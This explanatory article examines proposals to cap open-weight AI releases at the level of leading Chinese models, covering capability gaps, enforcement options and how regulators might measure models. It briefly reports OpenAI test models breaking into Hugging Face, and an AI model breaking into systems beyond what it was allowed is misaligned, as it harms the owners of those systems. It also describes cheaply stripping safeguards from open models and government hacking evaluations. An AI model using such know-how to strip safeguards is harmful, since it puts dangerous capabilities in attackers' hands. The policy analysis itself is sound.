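# Caps on open-weight AI releases set by what rival countries have released

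## Open-weight models and the countries that publish them

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models come from China, while the strongest models overall come from American companies that do not publish their parameters. Both governments have begun to consider limits on what a company may publish. In July the *Washington Post* reported that American officials and companies were discussing a cap on open releases at the level of the leading Chinese open models. In October China proposed export licences for model parameters, with one test based on a model's world ranking. Under either rule, one country's limit would depend on what developers elsewhere have done.

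### What a download gives the user

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over trillions of words of text, until the arithmetic produces useful answers. The file contains what the model has learned and most of what its developer paid for. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about the industry. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive, though running the model takes a server full of specialised chips.

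Users of a closed model send text to the developer's servers, through an app or an API (a channel by which one program calls another), and get text back. The developer keeps the model file and can log the exchange, refuse it, raise the price, or close the account. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it in private without anything further from its developer, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), and pass the altered version on. They can also train away the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. The House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from the Chinese developer Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A developer cannot recall a model file that others have already copied.

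Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source, although the press and many developers use the two interchangeably. A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and training code, so outsiders could in principle rebuild it and check what went into it. Most open-weight developers publish neither, so the user gets something like a finished program with permission to modify it. That permission varies from model to model. The research group Epoch AI's database separates open-weight models with unrestricted use, such as Zhipu's GLM-5, from those with licences that restrict use, such as Google's Gemma 4.

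Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, along with the reasoning if it can get it, and trains its own model to produce the same. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, so it can use a closed model to train an open one. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. According to the House committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* notes that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress. American developers have meanwhile begun to hide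 their models' step-by-step reasoning, which makes copying harder. If the committees are right, the gap between Chinese and American models depends partly on how well American companies guard their models' outputs.

### How far the open models trail

The leading open-weight families in late 2026 are Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and GLM from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Some American companies publish open-weight models too, such as Thinking Machines, which released the 975-billion-parameter Inkling the day before Kimi K3 came out. But the best-known American laboratories tend to publish models well short of their best. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and released GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, GPT-5 scores 150 and gpt-oss-120b about 141.

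Epoch AI's most recent estimate of the overall gap between open and closed models is four months, or 8 points on the index (with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11). *Open-weight models*, a running list of Epoch's work, dates the estimate to May 29, 2026. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch found the best open-weight model available and measured how far back one had to go to find a leading model that was not significantly better, then averaged the results. The test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of the statistical resamplings. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

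Epoch also gives two reasons even this may be too small. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train on, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The first effect looks large in *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, where open models trail by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

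Later estimates mostly cover a single skill. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested hacking ability in the summer of 2026 and placed GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, again on hacking alone. Tom's Hardware cites that result as though it described AI in general. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December, puts the gap between the best Chinese and the best American models at six and a half months across all abilities. That comparison is slightly different because some Chinese models are closed.

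The gap appears to have widened since the spring. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The firm had recently changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores, so some of that difference comes from the new method. According to Tom's Hardware, tighter controls on chips and distillation could stretch the lag to nine months. In late 2026 the lag seems to be about half a year, and it is probably longer on tests that developers can't prepare their models for.

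### Why Chinese companies publish

A company half a year behind the leaders has trouble charging what they charge, but if it gives its model away, it can still win users, attention and outside developers who build on its work. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quoted in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), says that with American firms dominant at the frontier, China's leaders have tried to make the world depend on their open models.

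A shortage of chips is a second reason for Chinese developers to publish their models, because other companies can then run the models on their own hardware. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, and Chinese developers struggle to serve their existing customers. DeepSeek capped conversation length and daily use for its free users from November 16, 2026, to keep its chips for paying customers, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. OpenRouter is an American service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. Walker, its head of insights, reports in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that providers headquartered in the United States handle 44% of its traffic to Chinese-built models.

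Publication also pushes prices down. Any host can offer a published model, so hosts compete until the price is not far above the cost of running it. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the House committees' report that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text as Chinese ones. But Tunguz compared prices in July and found that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, from DeepSeek, was about 90% cheaper. The committees add that leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses, which state funds and subsidised computing help them bear.

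Influence abroad may be another motive for publishing weights. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House committees quote researchers at a state academy who describe cheap exports as a way to bind foreign users to Chinese technology. The committees are hardly neutral, and a government's wish for influence does not show that a start-up published its weights for that reason. The commercial motives would probably be enough to explain the release. Those motives may be weakening, since some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an API.

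The same calculation discourages the leading American companies from publishing their best models. They have the strongest models and the chips to serve them, and they earn their money by selling access. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If OpenAI published its best model, any company with a data centre could sell access to it the next day without having paid for the training. Safety is also a reason to withhold weights, because a company that publishes them can no longer choose who uses the model. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking capabilities. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) describes the American approach as a bet on frontier models and suggests that it may be losing ground to a cheaper open alternative.

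### How widely people use them

The publisher of an open model cannot see how it is used after it is downloaded, so every measure of use is partial. Download counts are a weak guide because an automated system may fetch the same file every night, while a company may download a model once, rename it and build it into products that millions of people use.

Traffic through services like OpenRouter, usually measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), is better evidence. Uren cites OpenRouter data from the House report showing that 60% of token requests from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Walker gives about the same share for OpenRouter's worldwide traffic in the early autumn and adds that two thirds of this open-weight traffic, or about 40% of all tokens on the service, ran on models from Chinese laboratories. In the week ending November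 22, six Chinese models alone accounted for 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

These shares measure token volume, which overstates cheap models' share of spending. Open-weight models processed 60% of OpenRouter's tokens but accounted for only 26% of the spending. The gap was wider on a similar gateway run by the software company Vercel, where open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August, up from 13% in April, for 14% of the money, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Anthropic alone took 64% of the money. Companies seem to send bulk work to open models and keep paying for closed ones where quality matters more.

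Gateway data also cover only part of the market, which causes errors in both directions. Many businesses buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through a cloud company, as Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* points out, and none of that traffic passes through OpenRouter. Customers of a service built for switching between models are also likely to care more about price than most. The data omit companies' use of open models on their own servers, too. The House committees stress this omission, warning that router data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, but say less about errors in the other direction.

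*Beijing's AI Playbook* came out on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation led by two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. It details how three American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, on infrastructure in the United States. One of them, an assistant, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It has since told the committees that it will look into phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. DoorDash has authorised and deployed several Chinese model families, and treats their output as untrusted.

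The cases are better evidence of how adoption happens than of how common it is, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so a count based on sales would have missed their use.

### Restricting use and restricting release

The committees mainly want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This would extend an existing order that keeps DeepSeek off the systems of federal civilian agencies. The bans would not limit what American companies may publish. The committees also want more American open-weight models, and recommend a national initiative with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

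A cap on release, unlike a ban on use, restricts a country's own developers before they publish and leaves everyone free to download models that foreign developers have released. To enforce a ban on use, officials have to find copies that people may have altered, renamed and built into other software, which the committees describe as far harder than locating a piece of telecoms equipment. To enforce a cap, they have to watch the fairly small number of companies able to train a leading model and judge each model before its release. A country can adopt either policy without the other. A ban on Chinese models in American agencies would not prevent a dangerous American release. Airbnb could still use Chinese models for customer support if the United States capped its own developers' releases.

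A cap can be absolute or relative. An absolute cap limits releases by a property of the model, such as the computing power used to train it or its score on a test of dangerous abilities. A relative cap limits a country's open releases by what others have already released, so the permitted level rises whenever a foreign developer publishes a stronger model.

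## The American proposal to cap releases at the Chinese level

The framework that the *Washington Post* described on July 13, 2026, would make it easier for American developers to publish models up to the level of the leading Chinese open models, but would cap releases at that level. Officials never said publicly which agency would run the scheme, how it would measure a model's capability, when the permitted level would change, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

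Part of the idea may have come from industry. In *6 months to live for open models*, the newsletter writer Nathan Lambert (2026) quotes an account of a June 9 meeting about the government's new programme for reviewing AI models. At the meeting, a representative of Reflection AI, an American start-up that builds open models but had not yet released one publicly, argued that open models should have exemptions based on their capabilities. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reports that firms like Reflection had pitched the administration on a framework for open models, which set off rumours of an executive order. Neither source mentions a limit at the Chinese level, so the pitch may not be the scheme the *Post* described.

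### The rule as a formula

Let c be the capability of the model that a developer wants to publish, k the capability of the reference model (here the leading Chinese open model), and m a margin, all measured on the same scale. The developer may publish if

c ≤ k + m.

An American open model may be better than the best Chinese one by at most the margin m, so if m is zero, it may equal the Chinese model but not beat it.

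A government can use this inequality as a ceiling, a safe harbour, or both. A ceiling forbids any release above k + m, but a model below the line might still need approval on other grounds. Under a safe harbour, officials promise not to hold up models below the line, but they might review models above it instead of banning them. The scheme in the *Post* seems to have combined the two, giving developers easier releases below the Chinese level in return for a limit at that level.

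Much depends on whether k stays fixed at its value on some date or moves with each foreign release. Events in the week of the *Post*'s report show the difference. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, give scores on Artificial Analysis's index for the models involved. The leading open model had been Zhipu's GLM-5.2, at 51. On July 16 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which scored 57, three points behind the best closed American model. Different versions of the rule would have given these limits:

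| Version of the rule | Limit on July 13 | Limit once Kimi K3 counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k frozen on July 13, m = 0 | 51 | 51 |
| k moves, m = 0 | 51 | 57 |
| k moves, m = 3 | 54 | 60 |

Under the frozen version, American open models would almost immediately have been stuck six points behind China's best. The last version allowed a three-point margin over China's best model. That summer, the best closed American model led by the same margin, so an American company could have published an open model just as good.

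A relative cap that is frozen becomes an absolute cap, since China's level determines only where it is first set. The cap also has to name a model, not just a score, because scoring methods can change. After Artificial Analysis changed its method, the best Chinese model in November scored only 47, even though the models had improved. A limit set at "51" in July would therefore have been above every Chinese model by November.

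A moving cap needs a rule for when a release counts. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own service before it published the weights. About a week after the launch, Duncan's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* still described free availability as coming soon. If the aim is to add nothing to what people can already download, k should rise only when the weights are out, and the reference should be the best foreign open model from any country. Tying the cap to China makes more sense if the aim is to keep up with a rival.

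### Who could enforce it

The *Post*'s report followed two government actions in June, and each suggests a different way of running a cap.

On June 2 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register (2026) as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then volunteer such a model for up to 30 days of government access before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for publishing AI models.

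This order could therefore support a voluntary cap, but not a compulsory one. It would also be awkward to use for measuring models, because its test is secret. A developer can't work out c and k in advance, and would have to ask the government whether its model was below the line. The order does allow officials to share their assessments with developers.

The second action was compulsory. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's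 Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented, because the order covered merely using a model, and says it raises legal questions. If the department's interpretation holds, it might extend to open weights, since publishing a model makes it available to every foreign national. Commerce would then be the most obvious enforcer of a compulsory cap, though nobody has tested the theory on a published model.

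The June episode also helps explain why an open developer might want a safe harbour. Anthropic could switch its models off when the letter arrived and back on after 18 days. A company that received the same letter the day after publishing its weights could not obey it. A promise made before release would therefore be valuable to an open developer, perhaps enough for it to accept a ceiling in exchange.

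### What became of the proposal

The administration neither adopted the idea nor ruled it out. On July 14 a senior White House official spoke of "plenty of ongoing work" beyond the June order, according to Semafor. Most of the publicly discussed options targeted Chinese models rather than American publishers. *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) lists tighter controls on chips and a supply-chain-risk designation, which would limit the models' use by companies that do business with the government.

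Officials also disagreed about how to treat Chinese AI firms. Rogin and Frankel report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, favoured a harsher approach, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more sympathetic to keeping the firms' models available. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes a post that describes Lutnick meeting several laboratories to discuss how American open models could reach parity with China's. A cap at the Chinese level would still have allowed them to reach parity.

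On August 4 the White House presented companies with its voluntary testing framework, which excludes open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once a developer has released them. That wording gives less assurance about restrictions before release, when a cap would apply. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials at the same meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models later, so the exemption may not last.

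The August decision probably took away much of the reason for a deal. Open developers had wanted an exemption from review, and now they had one without a cap. Smaller and open-source laboratories still worried that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). They couldn't check the terms because the White House kept the text private. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

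By November the discussion had moved to the users of Chinese models. Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The plan appealed because it would discourage use without new restrictions, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support. Reuters also noted that officials had not gone as far as restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

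As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no cap on open releases, and the July proposal looks dormant. The easiest way to revive it would be to bring open models into the August framework and exempt those at or below the Chinese level.

### Whether a cap would turn into a ban

Lambert, who published his article the day before the *Post*'s report, expected something harsher. He thought the most likely action was a ban or indefinite delay for any open model meaningfully above the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, and he expected it within six months. In the formula, this is a cap with k frozen in mid-2026. It would apply to both American and Chinese models, and Lambert expected the Chinese ones to reach it first.

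The forecast has about five weeks left to run, and so far it looks wrong. Kimi K3 passed GLM-5.2 within days. Lambert thought the main pressure for regulation came from the prospect of an open model with the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. In September, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, but no ban followed.

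The Zhipu case also shows how permissive a moving cap can be. If officials had set k by hacking ability, by September the cap would have let an American company publish a model about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld.

Lambert's objections to a ban deserve more weight than his timing. He argues that if the United States bans a model and China does not, a malicious user can still easily download it, so the ban does little for safety. He thinks only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and he doesn't see one coming soon. This is a strong argument against banning Chinese models but a weaker one against a relative cap, which would only stop American companies from releasing capabilities that people can't already download from China.

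He also predicts that the threshold for open models would rise more slowly than the one for closed models, partly because closed-model companies lobby more effectively. That seems right if officials have to approve each increase. Speaking about regulation in general, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would be obsolete 48 hours after completing its process, The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports. Both concerns favour a threshold that rises automatically when a stronger foreign model comes out.

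### Whether restriction cedes ground

*Model Panic*, a paper from the Washington think tank R Street, argues that limits on American AI send users to Chinese models without containing the capability. Its main example is Mythos, which Anthropic gave to a small group of organisations so that defenders would have a head start. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code using many older open-weight models in parallel. R Street also describes the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June as a boost for Chinese developers. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown order, and its founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction of certain frontier models.

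The Mythos example is less conclusive than R Street suggests, because Vidoc and Aisle searched code in which Mythos had already found flaws, and a flaw is easier to find when you know roughly where to look. But if groups of older models can come close to a much stronger one, a release somewhat above k may add less danger than you would expect from comparing single models.

R Street's argument about lost users concerns restriction in general and applies only partly to a cap. Under a cap, someone who wants a model at the Chinese level could still get an American one, if an American company built one. The United States would lose only the users who would have picked an American open model above the Chinese level. In June, by contrast, the government took two leading models away from everyone.

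The industry letter of July 24, which Microsoft posted as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), warns against "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. Nvidia organised it, according to Rogin and Frankel, and the signatories eventually included Google and OpenAI, though not Anthropic. The letter does not mention a cap at the Chinese level. It concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength.

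An incident that same month gave the signatories a good example. When OpenAI's test models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the guardrails on commercial AI services blocked Hugging Face's defensive work, so it used a Chinese open model instead. That model, released in June, was by definition no better than the Chinese level, so a cap would still have allowed an American equivalent. But if a model at that level couldn't handle an attack, the defender would need a stronger closed model with its guardrails relaxed. The June order provides for early access by trusted partners, but a small company under attack may not be one of them.

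Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter with a different proposal. According to thezvi's summary, he wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and does not want a ban on open weights. Under that policy, the government could block a dangerous American model even if China had published an equally dangerous one, whereas a relative cap with a safe harbour would allow the release.

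### Permanent second place

Lambert warns that policy could make open models a "permanent second class citizen" to closed ones. The leading American laboratories already treat open models this way, so a cap would only formalise their practice. A more serious worry for American policy is that a cap would keep the country's open models permanently behind China's.

If k is frozen, this objection seems decisive to me, because Chinese developers keep improving, American ones are not allowed to follow, and the gap grows with every release.

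If the cap moves with the best Chinese release and allows no margin above it, American open models can match that release but never surpass it. How much this restricts American developers depends on what they would release without a cap. No cap is in force now, and the House committees found that the United States still lacks an open alternative at the price and performance the market demands. American developers do publish open models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection's Beam, according to Reuters. But as long as these stay below the best Chinese models, a cap at the Chinese level doesn't hold them back.

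The harm would come later, when an American company was ready to release a model above k. If Reflection trained one, it would have to hold the model back, weaken it, or sell it as a closed service until a Chinese company caught up. Investors would foresee this and have less reason to fund an attempt to take the lead. So although the cap restricts nobody today, it could help keep American companies from ever reaching it.

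The rule would also tend to favour OpenAI and Google over the open-model specialists who seem to have asked for an exemption. A laboratory with a stronger closed model could prepare an open version and publish it soon after a Chinese release raised the limit, while a company without one might need months of further training to catch up.

Matching Chinese models might still be enough to win many American customers, since some worry about relying on Chinese models. It would probably help less in countries where buyers care mainly about price. The House committees also say that replacing a model can take months of work once a company has built it into its products, so an American model released a few weeks after a Chinese one may come too late to win customers who have already chosen.

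The obvious remedy is a positive margin, which would let American developers lead by up to m. But any release that used the margin would irreversibly give everyone a capability that no Chinese company had published, which is what the cap is meant to prevent on safety grounds. A larger m would allow a larger lead, but also the release of more new capability. A small margin might be reasonable if it kept investors interested. By November, though, the best closed American model was 18 points ahead of the best Chinese one on the revised index, so a three-point margin would have let an American open model cover only a sixth of that gap.

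The objection overlooks the possibility that Chinese companies stop publishing open models. The House committees and R Street both cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, k would stop rising, and the cap would hold American open models at the last Chinese level. The two countries' open models would be tied, but neither would be advancing. R Street argues that this is when the world would most need an American open ecosystem, because it could be the only one that neither government restricts, but a cap tied only to China would itself be an American restriction.

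## How to tell whether a model exceeds the cap

To apply the rule c ≤ k + m, a regulator has to measure c and k. It must choose a reference model, decide which abilities count, test both models under the same conditions and allow for error in the scores. It has to repeat these steps whenever someone publishes a stronger model.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does much of this work. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which can issue testing guidelines but cannot make them binding, as Just Security notes. A compulsory cap would therefore need another agency or a new law to give CAISI's results legal force.

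### Choosing the reference model

Which published model is strongest may depend on the skill. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu launched in August 2026, tied with Kimi K3 at 60 on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 leads all other open models on hacking. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, so Kimi K3 would have remained the reference model during the delay, even for hacking.

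One solution is to set a separate k for each ability, equal to the best score of any published model, and require the candidate not to exceed any of them. This fits the safety aim because a user can download several models and use each for what it does best.

### Choosing what to measure

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both publish a composite index. Epoch borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the central equation:

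expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the values that best fit all its results, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A composite index suits a cap meant to keep American companies level with Chinese ones, but it is a poor guide to danger. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low overall despite being very capable in its field. A model that was good at hacking but mediocre at everything else could therefore stay under the cap.

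Tests of dangerous abilities avoid that problem, but they are easier to find for hacking than for biology. The biology benchmark in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measures whether the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right, so the result can't serve as k for biological ability. The nonprofit SaferAI compared abilities on hacking and biology tasks and put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

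The tests also have to be hard enough to separate the models. On one set of school mathematics problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 97.8% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 95.0%. A cap based on that test would have let an American company publish a model like Mythos Preview, which scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at writing software exploits.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a simpler measure. A developer knows how much it used before anyone tests the model. But developers keep finding ways to train better models with less compute, so it is a poor predictor of ability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, whose March 2023 version scores 126 on the index. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, was trained with little more than a quarter as many and scores 148. A compute cap at Kimi K2.5's level would have blocked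 GPT-4, a far weaker model. The regulator would also have to guess the compute behind a foreign reference model, and Epoch's table has no estimate for Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.1.

Which of two open models ranks higher can depend on the measure used. The table uses figures from Epoch and CAISI, and the simulated-business results that *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports.

| Models compared | Yardstick | First model | Second model |
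| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 | Money in a simulated business | $4,432 | $1,198 |
| GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 | Epoch's index | 146.6 | 148.2 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 43.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2 | Training compute (10^24 operations) | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2 | Epoch's index | 140.8 | 146.5 |

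Even the composite indices disagree. GLM-5 had the top open-weight score on Artificial Analysis's index, but Epoch ranked Kimi K2.5 above it. Some of these reversals may be noise, since CAISI's error on the software test is about 5 points for each model and Epoch's intervals for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 mostly overlap. But if Kimi K2.5 set the cap and the regulator ignored this uncertainty, GLM-5 would be under the cap on Epoch's index and over it on the simulated business test.

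If a cap is meant for safety, I think a model's dangerous abilities should determine whether it exceeds the cap. A composite index could still help the regulator choose which models to test.

### What government testers have found

CAISI uses a version of the educational-testing model in which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and published the results on May 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

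In July CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In ExploitBench, one of its hacking tests, a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones, GPT-5.5 reached 40.7% and Mythos Preview reached 57.2%.

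UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down the institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill or has trouble carrying out a long plan.

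The most recent of these evaluations is the two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23 and updated in August. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The simulated network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

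Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. For someone who can run the model as often as they like, that success may matter more than the average. If the true success rate is 10%, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success against a well-protected company would be less likely.

### Testing both models under equal conditions

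CAISI ran the Chinese open models on its own servers and, in its longer tasks, gave all the models the same agent software and token budgets. For the capability tests, it used versions of the American closed models with their outer safeguards off, so that blocked requests would not lower their scores. It left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models. A tester enforcing a cap on open releases should probably remove those refusals too, because users of open models can remove them.

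An equal budget could mean equal tokens or equal spending. UK AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt at the network attack. At the developers' prices, that came to about $85 for Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. Equal token budgets show which model is more capable per attempt, but equal spending may be closer to what an attacker would do.

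Even the wording of a prompt can affect the result. CAISI used a prompt from Zhipu in its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. UK AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' scores and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A regulator that did the same when testing a Chinese reference model would set k too low.

### What users add after release

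A model's score on release day reflects the methods people know at the time. Users may later connect the model to tools, fine-tune it, or find better ways to split a long task into steps.

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Two months later OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that developers could cheaply give existing open models much of this ability by fine-tuning them on a reasoning model's answers. The American company Nous Research later trained Llama 3.1 405B to reason in this way and published the result as Hermes 4 405B. A tester in July 2024 had no established way to measure how much such training could improve the model.

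A relative cap handles this problem better than an absolute one. If a new method improves the candidate and the reference equally, a candidate that was below the cap stays below it. There is some evidence that comparisons can stay the same when the method changes. When UK AISI raised its token limit on the short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models.

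But later improvements may help the candidate more than the reference. The candidate may have more unused potential, or its developer may know of an improvement that it hasn't published. The regulator could try to improve both models before testing them, or set a negative margin, which would require the candidate to score below the reference and so leave room for later gains, but neither would help with a method that nobody has discovered yet.

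*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family was evaluated with all four approaches the paper proposes for open models, and most were evaluated with none.

### Deciding when the scores are close

Suppose a candidate scores 2 points above the reference, each score has a standard error of 3 points, and the margin is zero. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, which is roughly twice the lead. If the regulator had no earlier reason to think either model was better, there is about a 68% chance that the candidate is really better.

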